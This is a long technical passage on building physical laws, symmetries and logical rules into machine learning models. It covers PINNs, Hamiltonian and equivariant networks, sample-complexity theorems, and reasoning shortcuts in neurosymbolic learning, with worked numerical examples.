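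The first sum runs over N readings, and the second runs over M collocation points, the times at which the program checks the equation. The designer chooses the weight λ. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms with equal weight. The program gets dT_θ/dt by automatic differentiation, the technique that also computes the training gradient. Collocation points need no measurements, so the designer can check the law at thousands of points using only more computation.

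If k is unknown, training can adjust it along with the network's parameters. *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems* (2025) tests this approach on noisy data. But the equation can't replace every observation. A cup that stays at 20 degrees also has a residual of zero, and only the readings or a known starting temperature rule it out. When the starting state and the conditions at the edges of the region are fully known, together with the equation they usually determine the whole solution, so many PINN studies train with no other labels.

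### Conservation laws built into the architecture

An ideal spring without friction keeps its total energy. An ordinary network that takes the position q and momentum p of a weight on the spring, and predicts how fast each changes, has to learn this from data. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski proposed Hamiltonian networks in 2019, which conserve energy by construction. The network outputs a single number H(q, p), which plays the role of the total energy, and the program computes both rates of change from its slopes:

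dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which H itself changes then follows from the chain rule:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The two products cancel for any H the network represents, so even an untrained network conserves its own H. Training fits H by comparing the computed rates with measured ones. This restricts the model to pairs of rate functions that come from a single energy function.

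For a unit weight on a unit spring, the correct rates are dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. An ordinary network might instead learn p + 0.01q and −q + 0.01p. The energy then grows by 2% per unit of time, and after 16 swings it is more than seven times its correct value. A Hamiltonian network with an error of similar size, H = (1.01q² + p²)/2 instead of (q² + p²)/2, swings about half a percent too fast, but the swings never grow. The network is guaranteed to conserve only its learned H, which may differ from the true energy. Simulating the motion in finite steps also adds small errors, unless the method is designed to avoid them.

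### Symmetry by averaging

A symmetry group is a set of transformations, such as rotations, that change a task's correct answer in a known way or leave it unchanged. A model is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way, and invariant if the output stays the same. A wind forecast should be equivariant, because rotating the weather map should rotate the predicted wind arrows with it, while a count of the storms on the map should be invariant.

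Any model can acquire a symmetry through averaging, even after training. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, give the formula for a finite group G:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ · f(g · x), summed over every g in G

The program applies every symmetry transformation to the input, runs the model on each version, undoes the transformation on each output (unless the answer is invariant), and averages the results.

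A model might score a four-pixel picture as 4a + b + 2c + d, where a and b are the brightnesses of the top row, left to right, and c and d are those of the bottom row. If only the top-left pixel is lit, with brightness 1, the score is 4. Rotating the picture clockwise by successive quarter-turns gives scores of 1, 1 and 2. A model that averages the scores over all four orientations gives each of these pictures a score of 2. Each pixel occupies each corner once during the rotations, so the averaged model is 2(a + b + c + d). Averaging reduces four adjustable weights to one, and if the designer averages during training, a label for one orientation also trains the answer for the other three. A more flexible model averaged in this way could still distinguish two neighbouring lit pixels from two diagonal ones, because no rotation turns one picture into the other.

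If the correct score for the single lit pixel is 3, the original model's squared errors are 1, 4, 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. The averaged model's squared error is 1. The improvement of 1.5 equals the mean squared distance between the four original scores and their average. Zhou and colleagues present this as a general result. Under squared error, averaging never increases the expected error if the correct answers have the symmetry and every transformed version of an input is equally likely.

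The second condition is easy to miss. If the lit pixel always appears at the top left and its correct score is 4, the original model is exactly right on every picture that occurs, and averaging introduces an error of 2. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on simulated physical systems, averaging did not help with one type of fluid flow. The equations and boundaries had the symmetry, but the starting states used in the tests did not.

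Averaging over all rotations, rather than just quarter-turns, requires an integral or a random sample of angles. Some groups, such as changes of unit, have no uniform average because their scale factors can be arbitrarily large.

### Equivariant layers

Averaging over quarter-turns requires running the model four times per input. An equivariant network instead builds the symmetry into each layer. Its first layer applies each small filter to the picture in four orientations, producing four maps of where the filter's pattern occurs. Rotating the picture by a quarter-turn rotates each map and moves it to the next place in the cycle of four. Later layers treat the four places alike, so their outputs change in the same way when the picture rotates. A final layer can average over positions and orientations to give an invariant answer, one that quarter-turns don't change, or keep track of orientation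 to predict a direction.

A network can apply the same filter in four orientations, using one set of weights for all of them. A three-by-three-pixel filter then has nine adjustable weights instead of the 36 that four separate filters would have. An ordinary convolutional network already shares weights in this way across positions in an image.

A designer can sometimes guarantee that a model respects a symmetry by choosing its inputs. The distances between the atoms of a molecule stay the same however the molecule turns or moves, so any function of those distances is invariant. In tests involving changes of unit and the symmetries of special relativity, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on invariant quantities matched or beat an unrestricted model corrected after training. Data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the examples, encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee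 it.

### When the law is only approximately true

Suppose the designer of the cooling model believes the room is at 25 degrees when it is at 20. The law can still match both readings, with a rate of 0.117 per minute instead of 0.1. It then predicts 30.3 degrees at 20 minutes, which is 2.2 degrees too high. After an hour it predicts 25.0 degrees when the cup is at 20.1. Taking the same two readings more precisely would not help, because the wrong curve passes through both of them.

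If later readings conflict with the physical law built into a model, the result depends on how the designer imposed the law. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, write two ways of imposing it as optimisation problems. A hard constraint minimises the data error using only functions with zero residual, meaning those that satisfy the law exactly. A soft constraint minimises the data error plus a penalty on the residual, weighted by λ.

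Imagine that the cup has stood overnight and the thermometer reads 20, while the designer's law still has the room at 25 and k at 0.1. For a constant prediction T, the soft loss is (T − 20)² + λ(0.1(T − 25))². The prediction that minimises it depends on the weight:

| How the designer imposes the wrong law | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Soft penalty, λ = 1 | 20.05 degrees |
| Soft penalty, λ = 100 | 22.5 degrees |
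| Soft penalty, λ = 10,000 | 24.95 degrees |
| Hard constraint | 25 degrees |

A soft penalty allows a model to depart from a physical law to fit the data. This helps when the law is wrong, but it also means that bad data, such as readings from a faulty thermometer, can pull the model away from a correct law. No particular prediction is guaranteed to obey the law, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues warn that a simulation which conserves energy only approximately may behave quite differently from the real system. A hard constraint guarantees that every prediction obeys the law, even where there are no data, but no amount of data can then correct the law. For example, a basic Hamiltonian network predicts that a real spring will oscillate forever, although friction would stop it. Similarly, a digit reader that is invariant to half-turns can't tell a 6 from a 9.

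Designers can sometimes relax a hard constraint. The laws that govern particle collisions have the symmetries of special relativity, but the beam and the detector single out certain directions. Zhou and colleagues describe recent networks that take the beam direction as an extra input, which lets them break the symmetry where the equipment breaks it.

Imperfect data can also conflict with a correct equation. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues trained PINNs with the exact form of Burgers' equation, a standard test equation for fluid flow, but used data from numerical solutions of varying quality. With data from a coarse grid of 81 points, the residual helped the network recover the main shape of the solution, but the error stopped falling at a level set by the flaws in the data. With a grid of 7,121 points, the results were indistinguishable from those with exact data.

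A low training loss doesn't show that the equation is right, because the loss measures agreement with whatever equation the designer supplied. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained networks to predict the flow in a box with a moving lid, and gave some of them an equation with a wrong coefficient. In one setting, errors of 5 to 100% in the coefficient changed the solution by 26 to 71%, although random differences between training runs may account for part of that change. The loss with the wrong coefficients stayed between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the right one.

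McShannon and Dietrich also propose a check that needs no data. It calculates the coefficient for which the finished network best satisfies the equation and compares it with the documented value. For Burgers' equation, the check flagged every network whose coefficient was off by at least 2% and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct ones. It can catch a typing error or a mix-up of units, but not an error in the documented value itself. The check also became much weaker when the coefficient helped determine the network's architecture. In a test on another equation, it missed errors of up to 2% when the same wrong value was used in both the equation and the architecture.

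### A simulator as the starting model

If a designer knows that a law is incomplete, a network can learn the difference between the law's predictions and the observations. For example, a simulator of the cup might have the right rate, 0.1, but the wrong room temperature, 25 degrees. It predicts 45.2 degrees at 10 minutes and 32.4 at 20 minutes, but the thermometer reads 42.1 at 10 minutes.

One can correct either the simulator's prediction or its equation. The correction to the prediction is zero at the start and −3.1 degrees at 10 minutes. A straight line through these two points gives −6.3 degrees at 20 minutes, so the corrected prediction is 26.2 degrees. This is two degrees too low, but a straight line fitted to the temperature itself, without a simulator, was off by 24 degrees. The correction to the equation is simpler, a constant c added to the simulator's cooling rate, which gives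 dT/dt = −0.1(T − 25) + c. The reading at 10 minutes implies that c is about −0.5. The corrected equation predicts 28.2 degrees at 20 minutes, which is almost exactly right because a wrong room temperature causes a constant error in the rate.

*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) applies this second form to more complicated systems, replacing the constant with a network. In the tests in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026), the correct equation gave the smallest errors and the wrong one the largest, but a learned correction brought the wrong equation's errors close to those of the correct one.

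A flexible correction to a simulator can fit the data and still be wrong. If the cooling rate is also uncertain, many combinations of rate and correction fit the same readings but make different predictions beyond them. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) therefore recommends having enough prior information on the scale at which the discrepancy varies in space and time. Learning a correction saves data when the simulator's remaining error is simpler than the original problem, which may not be the case if the simulator is poor.

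Simulators can also supply labelled examples. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe a classifier that tells electrons from protons by the pattern of energy they leave in a detector. Physicists have no formula for these patterns, but they can simulate as many labelled particles as they like. Flaws in the simulation may make the classifier less accurate. More seriously, testing it on simulated particles gives a misleading estimate of its accuracy, so physicists use real data to calibrate it.

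### Why a correct equation can fail to help

Even an exact equation helps only if training finds a function that satisfies it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can be difficult, using the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. The pattern starts as a sine wave, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The network received the equation, the starting wave and the condition that the two ends of the region match, which together determine the solution.

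Training worked at low wave speeds and failed when the speed, β, rose above about 10. To test whether the network was too small, Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the same architecture on slow waves first and raised the speed in stages. The errors below are relative to the exact solution.

| Speed β | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
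| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The network could represent the solution, so the fault lay in training. Training failed partly because the residual contains derivatives, which magnify fine ripples. An error of 0.01 sin(100x) changes the prediction by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 1, as much as an error of sin(x), which is a hundred times larger. The loss is therefore ill-conditioned, meaning that it is extremely steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Steps small enough for the steep directions make almost no progress along the flat ones.

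A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies the convection equation, but it is the wrong answer. Failed networks typically match the starting wave and then drop to zero over most of the region.

Researchers have since disputed the cause. Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the optimiser gets stuck at a point where the loss is still high. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blame the computer's arithmetic. The usual optimiser for PINNs stops when its changes fall below a set threshold. Single-precision numbers (about seven digits) are too coarse to resolve changes that small, so the optimiser stops too early. When they resumed a failed run in double precision (about 16 digits), the loss fell only slightly, but the error fell sharply. With β = 50, double precision cut the average error from 69% to 0.6%.

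But double precision isn't always enough. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) repeated the test on a wave equation with 144 collocation points inside the region instead of 10,201, and the network failed despite double precision. The residual was small at the collocation points and large between them, so the network had in effect learned to satisfy the equation only where the program checked it. Training succeeded after they added a penalty on the slope of the residual, which keeps it from rising sharply between the points. On the convection equation, the penalty and double precision together reduced the error to about 0.0005% with 800 points. The published results they compare this with came from other networks and training schedules, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

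Each explanation seems right for some cases. On a dense grid, arithmetic precision can be the limit, while on a sparse one the network can satisfy the equation at the points but violate it between them. Collocation points need no measurements, so a designer with enough computing power can use more of them. Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026) use more than 30,000 inside the region and don't regard overfitting as a real concern in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*.

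Webb and colleagues' method addresses the ill-conditioning by estimating how the loss curves in different directions, so that it can take long steps where the loss is flat. It first searches cautiously for a region where the problem is better conditioned, and only then reduces the loss quickly. On Burgers' equation it reached a relative error of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in under six minutes, while the best earlier result they cite was 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. But on the flow in a box with a moving lid, the error stayed near 10⁻⁴. They suspect that the loss itself limits accuracy there, since it has to balance momentum, conservation of fluid and the conditions at the walls.

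These gains come from small networks, which had at most about 17,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the main tests. According to *Preconditioned Physics-Informed Neural Operator Training* (2026), the computation required by the most effective methods of this kind grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The paper also considers less demanding variants impractical for neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve a whole family of related problems at once. Theory still lags behind practice. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) extends convergence results to methods that use curvature, but only in the limit of very large networks.

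## What theorems say about the number of examples saved

The simplest theorem about sample complexity depends on only one property of a learner, the number of functions in its hypothesis class H. Suppose the class contains the correct function, and the learner picks any function that agrees with all N of its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that function is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

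N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of functions in the class. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with N independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The class contains at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them agrees with all N examples is at most |H|e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives the bound.

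### A vote with ten inputs

Ten binary inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of them. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound for a learner that considers all of these functions is about 14,256 examples. If the designer knows that the answer depends only on how many inputs are 1, as in a vote, the learner can consider far fewer functions. The count has 11 possible values, which leaves 2¹¹, or 2,048, functions and lowers the bound to about 213 examples.

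The bound grows with the logarithm of |H|, so each halving of the class saves the same number of examples, about 14 here. A rule that eliminates half the functions therefore saves very few examples. The tally rule saves far more because it halves the class 1,013 times.

But 14,256 examples is far more than the 1,024 possible inputs. The bound guarantees that this many examples are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. For a more realistic number, suppose all inputs are equally likely, and a learner memorises the labels it sees and gets everything else wrong. It needs about 3,300 random examples to have a 95% chance of an error rate of at most 5%. A learner with the tally rule built in memorises one label per tally and needs 75 examples. The rule therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 44, whereas the ratio of the two bounds is 67.

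The saving also depends on which inputs occur. If only 11 inputs ever appeared, one for each tally, both learners would need the same number of examples. The two bounds would still be 14,256 and 213, because they hold for every distribution of inputs.

Much of the earlier theory about symmetry used measures such as the VC dimension, which replaces ln|H| when a class contains infinitely many functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1,024 for all functions of ten binary inputs and 11 for functions of the tally. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, object that a smaller VC dimension implies only that the restricted model does better on some distribution. On the distributions that people meet in practice, ordinary training might find nearly symmetric functions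 without help.

### Hints that need no labels

In the early 1990s, Yaser Abu-Mostafa developed a theory of how to teach a learner using hints, his term for known properties of the function being learned. A hint might be an invariance, or the fact that raising one input never lowers the output. The training program generates examples of the hint, which need no labels because they concern only how the model's outputs relate to one another.

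For the tally rule, an example of the hint is a pair of inputs with the same tally, such as 1100000000 and 0000000011. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's two outputs. If they are 0.9 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.25, whatever the correct label is. Training pulls the two outputs together, so a label for either input helps to correct both.

Each pair halves the number of remaining functions, provided earlier pairs haven't already linked its two inputs. Linking the 1,024 inputs into 11 groups takes 1,013 such pairs and leaves the 2,048 functions of the tally. Then 11 labels, one from each group, are enough to determine the function, instead of 1,024. The hint replaces the other labels with pairs that a program can generate, like the collocation points of a PINN.

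Abu-Mostafa's analysis uses two VC dimensions. One is for the class of functions that remains once the learner has absorbed the hint, and it indicates how many labels the learner still needs. The other is for the hint itself, and it estimates how many unlabelled examples the learner needs to absorb the hint. Elesedy and Zaidi credit him with observing that making a model invariant can't increase its VC dimension, which leaves open whether invariance helps on a particular task.

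### An exact gain for linear models

To prove a benefit greater than zero, Elesedy and Zaidi fixed both the distribution and the training method. Their model predicts a weighted sum of d inputs, each of which follows a bell curve, and ordinary least squares chooses the weights. The correct answer has a known symmetry, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². After fitting, they average the model over the symmetry group. With more than d + 1 examples, this lowers the expected squared error by

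σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

where n is the number of examples and dim A is the number of adjustable weights that the symmetry makes unnecessary. If the order of ten inputs doesn't matter, all ten weights must be equal, so dim A is 9. If only the sign of the first input is irrelevant, its weight must be zero and dim A is 1.

For a linear model with ten inputs whose order doesn't matter, 31 examples and a noise variance of 1, the ordinary fit has an expected error of 10/20, or 0.5, beyond the noise itself. Averaging the fit over all orders of the inputs removes 9/20 and leaves 0.05. The ordinary fit would need 211 examples to get that low, nearly seven times as many, and the ratio approaches ten at higher accuracy. The saving is far smaller than the number of possible orders, 3,628,800, because the model has only ten weights and a symmetry can remove at most the error that comes from estimating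 them.

### Why a finite group can multiply the data

A more flexible model can gain more from built-in domain knowledge. Kernel ridge regression predicts from a new input's similarity to the training examples and penalises functions that vary too sharply. With enough data it can approximate any smooth function, so it estimates more quantities as the dataset grows.

If a symmetry group G contains |G| transformations that leave the answer unchanged, each labelled example provides the label for up to |G| versions of the same input. These versions share one label and its noise, but knowing the symmetry can still reduce the error as much as having |G| times as many labels. This is because a function can be split into waves of increasing frequency, and estimating K waves from n labels with noise variance σ² gives an expected squared error of about σ²K/n. If only one wave in |G| has the symmetry,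 the learner can ignore the rest, and the error falls to about σ²K/(|G|n).

*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) gives the example of functions on a circle that stay the same when a mirror swaps left and right. Each frequency has two waves, a sine and a cosine, and exactly one of them has this symmetry. The constant function also has it. A learner that estimates frequencies up to 1 therefore needs two functions instead of three, a gain of 1.5. Up to frequency 10, it needs 11 instead of 21, a gain of 1.9. The gain approaches 2, the size of the symmetry group, only when the learner has enough data to estimate high frequencies.

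*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) proves a general version of this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and groups that reorder the coordinates. With n examples, the invariant kernel behaves as if it had n/ν, where ν starts at no more than 1 and falls towards 1/|G| as n grows. It falls more slowly for groups with reorderings that leave most coordinates in place, because these barely change many of the functions that the learner estimates first.

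They also tested this in a simulation with 12 inputs, using groups that shift the inputs cyclically within blocks. Six blocks of two give 64 transformations, and two blocks of six give 36. The group of 64 began to help only at larger sample sizes than the group of 36, so the larger group was not more useful with few examples.

Even the full factor may improve accuracy only a little. For functions on this sphere that have a limited slope but may have kinks, the error falls only as n^(−2/13), so multiplying the data by 64 reduces the error by a little less than half. The data saving is large because extra examples reduce the error so little on such a problem. Bietti and colleagues conclude that symmetry alone does not overcome the difficulty of learning rough functions of many inputs.

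The proof also covers answers that change only slightly under a set of transformations, such as shuffling nearby pixels in an image. The proven gain is then ν raised to a power below one, which can still be large but is smaller than the gain for an exact symmetry with the same ν.

### Why a continuous group can change the exponent

Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem covers many more kinds of input space and symmetry. If the correct function has s derivatives, the expected squared error of the invariant kernel is at most proportional to

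(σ²V/n)^(2s/(2s + d))

Inputs that the symmetry turns into one another count as a single input. V is the volume of the space that remains after merging them, and d is its dimension. A finite group G divides V by |G|, the number of transformations in the group, and does not change d, so n examples are in effect n × |G| examples. For shifts of a 28 by 28 pixel image, where a pixel shifted off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, |G| is 784. For reorderings of a set of five objects, |G| is 120.

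A continuous group such as rotations can also lower d. For example, if a system is learning the average temperature at each point on a planet, and temperature depends only on latitude, merging all the points at the same latitude reduces the surface from two dimensions to one. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many examples instead of 32. The data saving therefore increases by a factor of about 1.8 with every tenfold reduction in error. For a cloud of m points in space, where rotating or moving the whole cloud makes no difference, d falls from 3m to 3m − 6. If the order of the points is also irrelevant, n is in effect multiplied by m factorial.

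Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor on the hardest functions of this kind, so the upper and lower limits both improve with the symmetry. The counting bound has no matching lower limit, so its ratio of 67 might have come from loose reasoning.

These proofs concern kernel ridge regression and apply to neural networks only in special cases. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), Lavie, Levi and Kahn explain that an extremely wide network can behave like a kernel method whose measure of similarity stays fixed during training. Practical networks often learn new features, which changes that measure. Adly (2026) notes in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* that whether an ordinary network also gains a factor of |G| is an empirical question.

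### How a correct law speeds up learning

The theorems about physical laws also concern the rate at which error falls. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, analyse a learner that chooses the function f with the smallest value of

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖² + μ‖D(f)‖²

The learner minimises the sum of its error on the data, a penalty on rough functions, and a penalty on the physics residual, D(f), over the whole region. This learner is provably a kernel method whenever the law is a linear differential equation, which makes it possible to calculate how fast its error falls.

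The paper's worked example has one input, x, and the law df/dx = 0, which means that the quantity is constant. Without the law, the expected squared error falls as n^(−2/3). If the law is exactly right, the error falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, because only the value of the constant is left to estimate. Averaging n independent readings of a single number gives the same 1/n rate, with an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of each reading.

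If the law is only approximately right, both rates appear. Let m be the mismatch, meaning the size of the residual that the true function leaves in the law. Without the constants and logarithms, the bound on the error is

m · n^(−2/3) + n^(−1)

The next table compares this with n^(−2/3), the rate without the law, to show how much data the law saves. Real constants would change the numbers but not the pattern.

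| Examples used with the law | Saving, exact law | Saving, m = 0.01 | Saving, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 75 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 354 | 27 |

With an exact law, the saving keeps growing without limit as the learner gets more data. Any mismatch caps the saving, at about 32 for m = 0.1 and 1,000 for m = 0.01. An exact law and a slightly wrong one are hard to tell apart on a small dataset, because label noise causes most of the error.

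A badly wrong law does not make the rate worse than using no law, provided the designer adjusts λ and μ to the number of examples. For the cup of coffee with the wrong room temperature, a fixed penalty weight would keep the prediction wrong however many correct readings the learner had. The best weight depends on the mismatch, which the designer doesn't know, so the designer has to estimate that weight, for example by testing several on held-out data. A second paper by Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, *Physics-informed kernel learning* (2024), turns the theory into a practical algorithm and reports that it can be faster and more accurate than PINNs.

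Some correct laws leave more than a single number to learn. The convection equation removes the time dimension but allows any starting pattern, so the learner still has to find a function of position. The law amounts to a continuous symmetry, because moving forward in time and along with the pattern leaves the value unchanged. The exponent improves similarly to the way it does in the planet example.

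### Data from a moving system

Successive measurements of a robot or a machine are not independent, because each state follows from the one before. Proofs often cut the record into blocks and treat the blocks as independent, but that reduces the effective number of examples. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues, 2025) avoids this reduction. Its bound again has a slow term that shrinks with the mismatch and a fast term proportional to σ²/T, where T is the number of time steps. Stronger dependence between the measurements lengthens the period before the bound applies, but doesn't change the rate afterwards.

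The proof requires the law to be elliptic, which roughly means that it restricts sharp variation in every direction. The equation for steady temperatures in a solid is elliptic, but the convection equation isn't, because its solutions can be arbitrarily jagged. The correct function must also be very smooth, with at least six derivatives if it has three inputs.

Scampicchio and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated wheeled robot that cannot slip sideways. They trained a small neural network to predict its motion, with and without a penalty on sideways velocity, and averaged the results over 20 sets of training data. The error fell roughly as T^(−1.09) with the penalty and T^(−0.68) without it. At those rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes about eight times as much data with the penalty and 29 times as much without. Both networks eventually became accurate. These results agree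 with the theory, but the theorem concerns the best function in a class of smooth functions, and a trained network may not find that function.

### Assumptions that practice often breaks

All these theorems measure error on the distribution that supplied the training data. When labels come from a simulator, real data often follow a different distribution. Lavie and colleagues point out that flaws in a simulation limit how much its output helps with real measurements, however many examples it produces. The linear-model result also assumes that every transformed version of an input is equally likely, which is the condition that makes averaging safe. Photographs don't meet this condition, since upside-down street scenes are rare.

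The knowledge usually has to be correct as well. If the tally rule is false, the guarantee for 213 examples no longer holds, and adding more examples does not restore it. The main symmetry theorems assume exact invariance. The theorems about physical laws allow for a mismatch, but only in linear equations, which excludes Burgers' equation and most models of fluid flow.

Each label must also give the value, possibly with noise, of the function the learner is trying to find. In the digit-addition task, the label gives only the sum. Counting examples is not enough when the rules allow several interpretations of the concepts.

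Most of the rates describe large datasets and leave constants unspecified, but designers mostly use built-in knowledge when examples are scarce. A theorem may establish a 784-fold reduction in the number of examples needed when datasets are large, without determining the effect at 200 examples.

Finally, the proofs assume that training finds the best function in the class. Kernel ridge regression finds it by solving a set of linear equations. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find it, as the failures of PINNs on the convection equation showed. Lavie and colleagues note that deep networks often generalise well even when they violate the conditions of the available proofs, so built-in knowledge may still save examples when an assumption fails, but the proofs no longer guarantee it.

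## When rules leave the meaning of concepts open: proofs and tests

When labels give only the final answers, more than one set of concepts may explain them all. More labels of the same kind then can't show which set is right, no matter how many examples the rule seems to save.

### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Suppose a self-driving car has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its network learns two concepts, pedestrian and red light, from camera images labelled only "stop" or "go". Marconato and colleagues point out that the network can classify both as red lights and still get every answer right. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of concepts that still satisfies every rule and gives the right answers.

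The rule allows many such errors. A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both, or neither. The network must read an empty scene as empty, since any other reading would stop the car. But it can read each of the other three scenes in any of the three ways that lead to "stop". This gives 27 combinations of readings that fit all the labels, and 26 of them are wrong.

The error does no harm until someone uses the concepts for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues imagine adding an exception that lets the car drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. A car that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then drive at them. Its explanations would also be wrong, as would a formal proof that it always stops for pedestrians, because the proof relies on the network's own pedestrian concept.

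Exclusive-or is a simpler case. Each example shows two handwritten digits, either 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they match. Adding more examples of this kind therefore can't rule out the swap.

### Naming the clusters

He and Li worked out when the answers determine the concepts. They assume that the network gives two images the same reading exactly when the images show the same concept. All the 3s then form one cluster and all the 5s another, and training only has to find the right name for each cluster. Finding the names is a constraint satisfaction problem, like a Sudoku. The clusters are the variables, the concept names are the possible values, and each training example is a constraint on the names.

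If only one naming satisfies all the constraints, the task is learnable. The network misreads at most a fraction ε of the concepts, provided that

N > (1/κ) log(|B|/ε)

Here N is the number of labelled examples, B is the set of concept combinations that can occur, |B| is its size, and κ is the probability of the rarest combination. As in the proof for a finite hypothesis class, the chance that the training data misses at least one combination is at most |B|e^(−κN). Setting this bound equal to ε gives the formula. The argument limits only the error averaged over many training sets, not the error on each one.

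Addition passes the test. If two images from the same cluster have the label 6, that cluster must be the 3s. Every digit has such a pair, so only one naming fits. With 100 equally likely pairs and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 760 examples. This is more than necessary, because the formula requires all 100 pairs to appear, although the ten pairs of equal digits would be enough. But it doesn't count whatever data the network needed to form the clusters. DeepProbLog, which started without clusters, needed thousands of pairs to add reliably.

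If several namings fit, the task is unlearnable. Let L be the number of concepts and d the number whose names differ between the namings that fit. He and Li prove that, with unlimited data, the average error over the networks that fit is at most d/L. For exclusive-or, L and d are both 2, so the bound is 1, which no error rate can exceed anyway. The actual average error is one half, because one naming is entirely right and the other entirely wrong.

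Modular addition, in which the label is only the remainder of the sum after division by some number, gives intermediate cases:

| Label | Namings that fit | Digits in doubt (d) | d/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Remainder after dividing by 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 28,800 | 10 | 1 |

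The number of namings poorly predicts the error. Dividing by 10 leaves just two namings, but the wrong one shifts every digit by five. Dividing by 8 leaves more, and they differ only in whether they swap 0 with 8 and 1 with 9.

The proof of the d/L bound also gives every concept equal weight, so the share of images misread can exceed the bound when some concepts are more common than others. When the divisor is 9, only the digits 0 and 9 are in doubt, and the bound is 20%. If nine images in ten showed one of those two digits, the swapped naming would misread 90% of images, and the average over the two namings would be 45%.

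In He and Li's experiments, networks trained on remainders gave the right remainder about 98% of the time, whether the divisor was 9, 8 or 2. Their accuracy at reading the digits, which only a test on the digits would reveal, was 91% with a divisor of 9, 85% with 8 and 33% with 2.

### How much the clusters matter

Without the clustering assumption, even addition is ambiguous. A network flexible enough to memorise its training images could misread one particular 3 and 5 as two 4s, read everything else correctly, and still match every label. He and Li therefore pretrained their networks, the small ones without labels and the larger ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pretraining may have used some of the data that the rule appears to save.

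Pretraining doesn't guarantee that the clusters stay separate, either. In one published run with remainders after division by 2, the network read almost every odd digit as 0 and most even digits as 9. Such merging violates the assumption but is consistent with the labels, since the network can get every answer right using only one odd and one even digit.

An older condition, M-unambiguity, does not require perfect clusters. In *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024) restate it from their earlier work. M is the number of inputs per example. If all M inputs show the same concept, the answer must be enough to identify that concept. Adding two digits meets this condition because the doubles 0, 2, 4, ..., 18 are all different. Exclusive-or doesn't, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

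For pairs, M-unambiguity guarantees that the concept error is at most √(c(c − 1)R), where c is the number of concepts and R is the error on final answers. Because the images are paired at random, a network that sometimes reads a 3 as a 4 will sometimes misread both images in a pair of 3s this way and get the sum wrong. But the guarantee is weak. For ten digits, it ensures that the network misreads at most 5% of images only if fewer than 3 sums in 100,000 are wrong.

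Neither condition covers every case the other does. He and Li object that many real tasks, such as those involving driving scenes, never present the same concept in every position. Their own test, which assumes that the clusters exist, can succeed where M-unambiguity fails. For example, if each label gives the remainders after division by both 3 and 4, a pair of 0s and a pair of 6s have the same label, but only one naming of all ten clusters fits every pair.

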